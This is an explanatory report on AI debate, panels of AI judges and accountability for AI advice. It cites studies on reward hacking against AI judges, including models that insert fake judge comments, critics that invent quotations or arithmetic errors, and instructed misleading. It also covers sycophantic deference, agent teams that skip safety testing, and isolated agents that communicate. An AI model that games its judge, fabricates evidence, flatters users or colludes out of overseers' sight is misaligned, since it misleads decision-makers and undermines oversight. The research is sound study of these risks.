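*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why debate helps some AI judges and not others. The experiments used programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, and withheld only the official answer from the judge. One model proposed a solution and defended it, a critic read the solution and could agree or object, and a weaker model decided whether it was correct. Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it judged wrong. The paper compared debate with open consultancy, in which a single consultant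 argues for the answer it chooses. This is harder for debate to beat than consultancy in which the consultant must argue for a wrong answer half the time.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. This prevents a judge from doing well by approving everything. If 70% of the solutions are correct, such a judge is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 41%.

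| Debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked the solution, no critic | Judge checked the solution, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

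In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, it was about as good as the judge and so could add little. The last two columns show how often a judge who reached the right verdict had worked through the solution itself. The judges who gained from the critic kept working through solutions and tested the critic's objections, for instance by trying the input that was supposed to break a program. The other two often stopped checking and treated the criticism as testimony, which they summarised and weighed against the proposer's account.

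This is a promising hypothesis, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule. In every pairing, the two requirements were either both met or both unmet, so the results don't show which matters more. The size of the benefit also depends on the wording of the instructions. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with and without later rounds of rebuttal 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest a simpler procedure, in which the judge sees the proposed answer with one independent critique and no rebuttals. The right to reply to a cross-examiner matters a good deal in Fluet and Lanzi's model, but there the cross-examiner always wants the witness to fail, and the court cannot check the insinuation.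 In Elasky and colleagues' study, the critic was free to agree, and the judge could test what it said. A right of reply may still be valuable when neither condition holds.

### Disputed claims about Covid-19

People may be harder to persuade on subjects they already have strong opinions about. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged factual claims, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. GPT-4o, which had scientific sources to cite, argued both sides in 448 debates and one side in 448 consultancies.

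Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with sceptics and people with mainstream views of the pandemic each gaining about seven points. Consultancy barely changed overall accuracy, which went from 61.4% to 60.0%, because the two groups moved in opposite directions. The sceptics improved from 59.3% to 64.3%, while people with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 56.0%, so holding the accepted view of the pandemic did not protect them from a persuasive argument about a specific claim.

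In the consultancies, true arguments persuaded judges more often than false ones did. When a judge had started out wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer, the judge switched to it in 62 of 83 sessions (75%). Consultants arguing for a wrong answer still persuaded judges who had started out right in 71 of 140 sessions (51%). Judges were also badly calibrated after consultancies. Their confidence had a Brier score of 0.335, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. After debates the score was 0.231.

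Rahman and colleagues got better results from AI judges than Carro and colleagues did. GPT-4o judges given the views and demographic details of the human participants were correct up to 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the participants. But GPT-4o was also the debater, so this is not evidence that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The human results came from 896 sessions with only 68 people, who may not be typical of others with the same opinions.

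### People who check the answer themselves

Outside these experiments, someone who doubts an AI adviser can look things up. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), presented at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, tested whether this helps. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave a probability for each of two answers. They then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and gave new probabilities. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave final ones. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

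GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. People who received only its answers scored 74%, and those who also received its suggestions scored 73%. They each spent about 16 hours on research and did no better than if they had accepted every answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, their confidence in its answer rose after they read it and rose again after they did research to check it.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, which also affects intelligence analysts. The participants' explanations support this interpretation. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer", and treated this as a reason to trust the AI system. Another checked whether the research "aligned with" the AI answer and found that it did.

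Some increase in confidence was reasonable, however. Suppose an adviser is right 75% of the time and a search would expose half of its mistakes. Someone who searches and finds nothing wrong should then raise their confidence to

0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 86%.

If the search would expose only one mistake in ten, people who find none should raise their confidence in the advice to just 77%. Laypeople researching surgery for 20 minutes are probably closer to this case. Experts reviewed GPT-4's suggestions on the questions it had got wrong, and thought only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. People therefore err partly by overestimating the search. Team B's critics saw a similar error in the opposite direction, saying the panel had underestimated the significance of finding no submarine detection system.

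Recchia and colleagues also cast doubt on a well-known 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, which found that people who could talk to a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. In that study's transcripts for the factual questions, participants did best when they had asked the model nothing, and did worse the longer the conversation. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but participants may also have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else.

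That strategy can look like good oversight. If a person knows 30% of the answers for certain and, for the rest, accepts those of a model that is right on 75% of them, together they will get 82.5% right without anyone noticing a mistake. They do no better than the model alone once it knows everything the person knows.

People learn to distrust a bad adviser if somebody tells them the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss five reasoning questions with an AI adviser that was always right, always wrong or right half the time on the first four. With feedback after each question, students accepted a reliable adviser's advice 67% of the time and an unreliable one's 21% of the time. Without feedback, they accepted the reliable adviser's advice 38% of the time and the unreliable one's 48% of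 the time, which suggests they could not tell from the conversations which adviser was reliable.

Even when people received feedback, an unreliable adviser could still persuade them. In the first experiment, the last question was one each participant had been unsure about, and an adviser that had just been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61% of participants. People who realised the adviser was unreliable could not tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

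### How this compares with human trials

Several of these results match findings from courtrooms and mock trials. An expert whom nobody opposes is persuasive even when wrong, as the forensic analysts were in most of the trials that Garrett and Neufeld read. Hearing two sides reduces the influence of prior beliefs on the verdict, as Thibaut, Walker and Lind found in 1972. The feedback result closely resembles that of Jin and colleagues, whose participants became suspicious of silence only after they had repeatedly seen what silent senders were hiding. Like jurors, most people who ask an AI system for advice rarely get such feedback.

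Findings differ mainly on what an opponent adds. Levett and Kovera's mock jurors became more sceptical of an expert after an opponent replied, whether the expert's research was good or bad. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debates moved more than twice as many people towards the right answer as away from it. The form of the question may partly explain the difference. In a mock trial, doubt about the defence expert automatically helps the prosecution. But if a judge choosing between two rival answers comes to doubt both equally, their preference between them doesn't change. An experiment that asks for such a choice can therefore fail to detect the indiscriminate scepticism that Levett and Kovera found.

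The experiments by Elasky and colleagues are a fairer comparison, because their judges had to approve or reject a single answer. In the three successful pairings, the critic reduced false approvals by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct solutions. Levett and Kovera's jurors failed to be selective in this way. But Elasky's judges could test a specific objection to a program or a puzzle, while few jurors can test a claim about research methods. The difference in results probably depends more on what the judge can check than on whether the advocates are human.

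People also did better with AI debaters than the economic experiments would suggest. Albertazzi and colleagues found that hearing two opposed senders who could lie was no better than hearing one. Claude Opus 4.5 could also make things up when arguing for a false statement, yet its debates still helped. It may have argued less effectively for statements it could identify as false. If so, debate could help less when developers have trained the debaters to win.

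### Questions with no answer to mark against

Carro and colleagues left out questions without an established answer, because a change in a judge's opinion would not show that the opinion had improved. Ministers often need advice on such questions, for example whether to ban cattle offal from human food before anyone knows if it is dangerous. If a debate moved 20% of people from opposing a ban to supporting it, a researcher would have measured persuasion but could not tell whether the change was justified.

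Such a question also combines facts with values. An experiment like Rahman and colleagues' can show that people judge a claim about masks more accurately after a debate, but not whether they would make better decisions about requiring masks. Those decisions also depend on how much inconvenience a given reduction in risk is worth.

The honest side may also have an advantage on questions with known answers that it would not have on open ones. The debater who said that the United States had banned supersonic flights could point out that Concorde was already flying, and its opponent had to explain this away. On an open question, the decisive fact may not exist yet, or neither debater may know it. The debate could then favour whichever side has the more familiar arguments.

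The requirements that Elasky and colleagues identify are also hard to confirm in such cases. Somebody would have to show that the critic recognises wrong answers better than the judge does, which means checking both their judgements against correct answers. A ministry could test them on related questions with known answers, such as old forecasts or factual claims within the policy dispute, and assume that the critic's advantage carries over. Elasky and colleagues say that their experiments do not show whether it would.

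Researchers can still look for some faults without knowing the answer. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models held 60 debates on policy motions and privately estimated their own chances of winning. Two opponents' chances cannot add up to more than 100%, but in 61.7% of the debates both models' final estimates were 75% or more. At least one debater in each of those pairs must have been overconfident. These estimates do not show which one, or whether the policy was a good idea.

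## Tests of whether AI advisers meet the conditions that human procedures assume

When nobody can check advice against a known answer, the decision-maker has to trust the procedure that produced it. Human procedures assume, among other things, that the checkers are independent, that the adviser is candid, and that someone is held accountable for mistakes. Researchers can often test these assumptions more directly in AI systems than in people, and several teams did so in 2026.

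### Nine judges that count as two

Developers often have a panel of AI models grade answers, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers had chosen. If the models had made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8%.

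A formula from survey statistics expresses how much a panel loses when its members err together. Let K be the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the judges always err on the same questions. The panel is then worth

K ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2. More models would hardly help, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, or about 2.6. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that even 32 models were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 votes on three tasks of this kind.

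Asking one model repeatedly is worse still. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took several verdicts from the same model on LLMBar, a benchmark of deliberately misleading pairs of answers. The errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for models in the Qwen3 family and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. At 0.95, nine judges count as

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.95) = 1.05.

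The last column of the table gives the chance that two judges are right when they agree, assuming each is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions.

| Correlation of errors | Nine judges count as | Upper limit for any panel | Two judges agree: chance they are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | None | 94% |
| 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 87% |
| 0.69 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 83% |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 80% |

Unanimity is therefore less reassuring than it looks. The nine models Kohli tested all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas they would have been wrong on about 0.02% if they had been independent. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. The correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the most similar pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

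Kohli estimates that ten human readers would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. Kohli drew each reader's answer at random from the pool, so the estimate leaves out any habits that particular readers share and may overstate their independence. Ambiguous sentences could also explain some of the models' shared errors. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of readers agreed, the nine models still counted as only about 2.7 independent ones.

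Models with different designs can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined Jev, a model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. The study compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors in grading essays, dialogues and other work with the grades three ordinary language models gave the same items. In 96% of cases the language model had given the same wrong grade, compared with 50% expected if the errors were independent. Human graders had disagreed with each other about most of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible.

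Small models show the same pattern. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models mark solutions as correct or incorrect. The best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model. Letting the models discuss their verdicts lowered accuracy in every arrangement they tried. Carro and colleagues also found no significant gain from having copies of one model vote.

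Choosing the panel more carefully helps slightly. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two of them. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd, but panel accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points because the strong models had been duplicating each other. Finding such a panel requires a set of questions with known answers. Developers also have to make sure the checkers stay isolated from each other. METR, an independent evaluator, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had been communicating.

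### Training an adviser on the judge's verdict

AI developers who use an AI judge's approval as the reward in training come close to altering an adviser after each judgment to make it more convincing. An expert witness may get better at persuading juries over a career, but nobody alters the witness this way after each trial.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems. A judge read each solution without seeing the correct answer, and the model's reward depended on the judge's estimate of the chance that the solution was right. Wang tried 12 combinations of model and judge, and tested the models on 200 other problems with known answers. The smaller model's results show how far the judge's approval can diverge from the accuracy of the solutions.

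| Judge | Solutions the judge accepted, before and after training | Solutions that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Average accuracy rose by no more than 4 percentage points at any stage in any of the 12 combinations, partly because the models were hard to improve with so little training. When Wang rewarded them for correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points, but the smaller one still showed no detectable gain. The judge's errors therefore explain why the smaller model got worse under weak judges, but not why it failed to improve under the strongest.

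Better judges were harder to fool, but not immune. Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it initially accepted 80% of correct solutions. At that mark, the 7B judge accepted 16% of the smaller model's wrong solutions before training and 47% late in training. It also accepted a solution from the larger model that correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Testing a judge on ordinary answers can therefore greatly overstate how well it will do once a model has trained against it. This directly supports Buhl and colleagues' worry that debaters could steer towards a judge's rare mistakes.

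*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding an opponent with a reason to point out errors stops a model from learning to convince its judge of wrong answers. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. In the basic setup, the model wrote a solution, the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. In the debate setup, the same model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the vote and was rewarded with the share of votes against it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to evaluate the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

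Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% in the comparison run. The critic recovered 2.1 of the possible 4.7 percentage points of improvement, or 45%. The results after the peak matter more, because without the critic the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy fell, and a developer without an answer key would not have known when to stop. With the critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak.

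The model trained without a critic learned crude tricks, such as inserting comments in its solutions that were written as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The model in the debate setup did not learn to do this, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem faulty.

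The critic could hack the judge too. In early trials with no length limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues solved this by penalising critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words, but the limit also prevents the critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They think debate training leads to a hacked judge by default without some such restriction. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

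A right of reply mattered when the judge was weak. The researchers stopped the judge from reasoning at length, so it probably could not solve the problems itself. The critic then began to bluff, for instance by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the first player reply restored accuracy nearly to the level reached with the stronger judge. With the stronger judge, a reply made no difference. These results fit both Fluet and Lanzi's warning about cross-examination without re-examination and Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add little when the judge can test an objection directly.

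All of this concerns mathematics, where a judge can at least try to redo the calculation. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Even in mathematics, the critic improved only slowly, although the same model quickly learned to classify solutions accurately when that was its task. An honest critic would probably find it even harder to persuade a judge on a question about policy or ethics.

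### Guessing, and agreeing with the user

An adviser who admits when they don't know something is much easier to use safely. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The test's "hallucination rate" looks only at the questions a model did not get right, and is the share of those that it answered wrongly instead of declining.

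The rate varies widely among leading models. In November 2026 it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A year earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the original version of the test. The questions have changed since, but a difference that large suggests that developers can reduce guessing.

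The rate is not the chance that a given answer is wrong, which also depends on how much the model knows. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, and that one guesses on 59% of the rest and the other on 4%. Of the answers the first model gives, the share that is wrong is

(0.4 × 0.59) ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.59) = 28%.

For the second model it is under 3%. A decision-maker who sees only the answers could rely on the second model far more, although both models know the same amount. It is less clear how well the test predicts whether a model will admit ignorance on harder questions, because declining to name an obscure date is easier than recognising that the evidence on a new disease supports no conclusion.

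Models can also shift their answers towards what the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. Aaron Fanous and colleagues tested this in *SycEval* (2025) by having users object to answers from three leading models of the time on mathematics and medicine. In about 15% of cases, the model switched to a wrong answer. The same year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers as better, so training on users' ratings would tend to encourage flattery. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may defer more or less.

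Deference resembles the adversarial allegiance of human experts, but it is harder for a decision-maker to notice. In court, the two sides' experts drift in opposite directions, and the jury at least sees that they disagree. A minister who asks an AI adviser about a policy they favour sees only one answer, tilted towards their own view. The adviser might have tilted its answer the other way if a sceptical colleague had asked.

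Training rewards can also make an AI critic take a side, somewhat like a hired expert. Kenton and colleagues gave some critics an "Honest Broker" instruction to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. They told others to make the strongest case against every solution. Because training rewarded both more whenever the solution lost votes, both ended up nitpicking in the same way. Early in training the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. An instruction to be impartial is therefore weak evidence of how an adviser will behave if its training rewarded partisanship.

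### Who has something to lose

Some people think the main obstacle to relying on AI advisers is that they have nothing at stake. In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people control an AI system only if at least one of them can notice when something is going badly wrong, object, halt the system and undo its actions, and would lose something by failing to act. They want a named person to be responsible for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. They also distinguish answerability, which means having to explain a decision, from accountability, which means that the explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty, so records that cannot change anything provide only answerability.

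One reply is that human institutions punish honest mistakes lightly and still work to some extent. Heavy penalties can also make advice worse, as when intelligence analysts who expect blame hedge their forecasts. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise this danger and give the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging the decision instead of the outcome, by asking whether the person disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered any warnings in writing. Someone who made a reasonable decision that turned out badly could then use the record in their defence.

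A more serious difficulty is that having something to lose does not enable anyone to find a mistake. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study researched GPT-4's answers at length, and it did not help them. A named official in the same position would mostly be there to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. The proposal therefore makes most sense for duties that a layperson can perform, such as insisting on an outside review or delaying a decision until someone has answered an objection.

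Training makes penalised behaviour less frequent, but it does not reliably give an AI system something to lose, because people can penalise only the errors they detect, and Wang's judges were rewarding errors. The people who can be held accountable are the developer and whoever decided to rely on the advice.

Naming who is responsible may also help because otherwise everyone leaves the problem to someone else, a pattern psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in teams of AI agents. In the main experiment, either one agent or a team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a manager agent and eight coders who each worked on one part.

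The instructions contained two goals that could not both be met. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them to meet the first goal, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The researchers measured how each group of agents handled the conflict, repeating each arrangement about 30 times.

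Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from how the same model behaved alone or from how the team did on another task.

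Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would miss sick patients, and to try to fix this when they did notice. On the sepsis task, the average gap across models shrank from 24 points to 4 after the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, so diffusion of responsibility probably explains most of the gap. The evidence from the recommender was weaker because the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Another Claude model classified the behaviours by reading the transcripts, and it may overlook some of the same things the agents did.

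Peer review among the agents did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system, and neither did a group chat. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out what the whole system had to achieve. Authority matters because noticing a problem does not ensure that it gets fixed, as the IPCC's glacier error showed.

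The safety lead had no salary or reputation to lose and could not be imprisoned, so at least for these models, a clear assignment and the power to act were enough to improve the result. This suggests that some of what institutions achieve through accountability comes from making clear who is responsible for what. It does not refute Rosenbacke and colleagues, whose concern is people with reasons to ignore problems. The experiment used only Claude models, and it treated the single agent's choice as the standard, although a hospital might reasonably balance cost and safety differently.

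### What overseers can do to a model but not to a witness

Overseers can also ask an AI adviser the same question in a hundred fresh sessions at little cost, whereas a human witness who is asked twice will remember the first answer. Rao and Callison-Burch paid six cents to run Jev on about 5,000 grading decisions, and between about $2 and $20 to run each of the language models. When they ran one of the language models twice on 82 of the items, 71 of the verdicts matched. It would have been sensible to send the other 11 to a person. The matching verdicts deserve only slightly more trust than before, because repeated answers from one model tend to contain the same errors.

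An overseer can learn more by changing an irrelevant detail of a question than by repeating it. Yang and colleagues had models choose the better of two answers, then reversed the order of the answers. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the more accurate judges, changed its choice in 14.7% of cases. If one answer is better, one of the two conflicting choices must be wrong, so an overseer who knows none of the correct answers can still work out that the model's average error rate was at least 7%.

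Overseers can also rerun a model with only its instructions changed. Murrie and colleagues needed an elaborate deception to detect allegiance in forensic experts, and still could not say which of them were biased. With a model, overseers can submit the same case file twice, once on behalf of each side, and compare the results. Laddha and colleagues did something similar by giving the same AI judges six different personas. LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6% when it was told to be lenient, while Qwen3-14B's moved by about 0.1 points. This would show a department choosing between the two which one its staff could sway more easily.

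If an adviser defers to its users, the department can keep it from knowing who is asking. Robertson and Yokum's blinded human experts needed an intermediary to hide the client's identity. For a model, a clerk or another program may only need to delete the name and rewrite the question neutrally. Some clues will remain, because the choice of question can suggest which answer somebody wants. No study seems to have measured how much such rewriting would reduce deference in government advice, but such a study would be easy to run.

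Finally, overseers can plant errors, as medical journals did to test their reviewers, and can do so continually. In 2024 OpenAI had contractors insert bugs into code and found that AI critics caught more of them than paid human reviewers did. Kenton and colleagues instructed the adviser itself to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but training on the judge's verdicts raised it to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. They also told a critic to mislead the judge. When the judge was weak, the critic kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it.

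The researchers call this a mild test, because a model instructed to mislead may do so less skilfully than one that has learned to mislead. The adviser sometimes revealed its instructions with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Tests that plant errors should also include sound work, which the journal experiments left out.

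## AI advice inside courts, journals and governments

Experimenters can score an AI adviser because they know the answers. The cryptographers, conference organisers and officials who relied on AI systems' work in 2025 and 2026 usually didn't, so they needed other checks. Their cases are recent, few have a comparison group, and many became public only because something went wrong or the people involved chose to describe them, so they are weaker evidence than experiments. But they show which checks caught a mistake or settled a question, and which parts of the advice were left to someone's judgment.

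### A proof and a judgment about risk

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers of mathematical results found by an internal version of its Claude model. They concern lattice cryptography, which protects secrets with hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, already relies on ML-KEM. One paper describes a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice used in these standards, and the other three support the security of lattice systems.

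Anthropic also published the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so people can know the proofs are correct without trusting Claude or following the argument. Someone still has to compare the formal statements in Lean with the claims in the papers, because a correct proof of a slightly different theorem would pass the same check. Martin reports that, according to Anthropic, only AI models had made this comparison. It is a good task for a human expert, since reading a statement takes far less time than checking its proof.

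People who use ML-KEM want to know whether their messages are safe, which the theorem does not tell them. A new panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), took up that question. Several of its members had received the results two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that, for lattices with a fixed number of components, the cost of the attack grows roughly as n^(O(log n)), where n is the size of each component. This can be written as

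2^(c × (log₂ n)²),

where c is a constant that the O notation leaves open. Both standards use n = 256, so log₂ n is 8 and the cost is 2^(64c).

Suppose that c is 16 and that an older attack needs 2^(n/2) operations. At n = 256, the new attack needs 2^1,024 operations and the old one only 2^128. The new attack is still slower at n = 4,096, but at n = 8,192 it needs 2^2,704 operations against 2^4,096. These constants are invented, but the scale is realistic. CIRG estimated that attacking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations. But if somebody found a variant with c = 1.5, it would need only 2^96 operations at n = 256, fewer than the older attack. The same formula describes both variants, so the proof of the growth rate cannot rule out the faster one.

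| Question | Who answered it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Do the proofs follow from the formal statements? | Anyone who runs Lean | Mechanical check |
| Do the formal statements match the papers? | AI models | Reading and comparing |
| What would the attack cost today? | CIRG | Estimate, with help from AI models |
| Will someone improve it enough to matter? | CIRG, which left it open | Judgment |
| What should users do? | CIRG and the standards agency NIST | Judgment, including how much risk to accept |

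CIRG thought it reasonable to expect a better attack in the near future, but did not know whether it would make the standards easier to break. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could support, and combine systems based on different mathematics. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Keegan Ryan (2026) of the security company Trail of Bits told people already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a rushed change could introduce a worse mistake. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. It also urged organisations still using older cryptography to switch much faster.

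These recommendations mostly address different people, so they conflict less than they seem to, but they all go beyond the theorem. NIST had a stake in the answer because it was judging standards it had issued. CIRG's separate finding that the attack falls far short of breaking those standards is therefore valuable. The panel also urged NIST and other bodies to standardise more systems based on different designs.

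Another warning that week was much harder for outsiders to assess. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency advised an immediate move to quantum-resistant cryptography, prompted by unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic separate from the four papers. There may be good reasons for not publishing an attack on systems in use, but a company deciding how much to spend on a quick switch has to trust the agency, as readers of a secret intelligence estimate do.

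Failed attacks are informative too. Anthropic said it had found no better way for ordinary computers to break any mainstream lattice system. How reassuring this is depends on how hard it looked, so CIRG asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems they could not break and how much effort they spent on each. An earlier case suggests that AI systems can search for attacks more effectively than experts who have spent years looking. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system that had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard. Its designers withdrew it the next day.

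### Twice as many papers

Computer scientists now have to review far more AI-assisted work. The public list for STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, shows 1,665 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years. If three members of its 99-person committee read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read, compared with 24 for a committee of the same size a year earlier.

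According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools let people make progress on important problems without understanding them or why anyone cares about them. Such an author may have a correct proof but be unable to answer questions about it. The organisers therefore limited each author to five submissions, put authors' names on papers and made all submissions public. They expect this to discourage unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers give the papers to AI systems without breaching confidentiality. Authors and reviewers can use AI but must disclose how.

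The most unusual rule requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a human author explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* do not require reviewers to watch it, but let them reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The video tests whether someone understands the paper and can take responsibility for it, not whether the paper is right. A fluent presenter can still defend a false theorem, and reviewers can reject a correct paper because its presenter was nervous. Reviewers also cannot interrupt a recording. A ten-minute conversation in which a reviewer asks why a step is necessary would be harder to rehearse for.

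The organisers call the rules experiments but introduced them all at once for everybody, so nobody will be able to separate their effects. Submissions slightly exceeded the 1,200 to 1,600 they had thought reasonable to expect, but there might have been many more without the limit. ICLR, a machine learning conference whose submissions tripled to 60,000 in a year, set a looser limit of 20 papers for most authors and a stricter limit of one for newcomers in its 2027 policies. Limits like these reduce reviewers' workload by restricting who can submit, regardless of how good the papers are.

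### AI systems as reviewers

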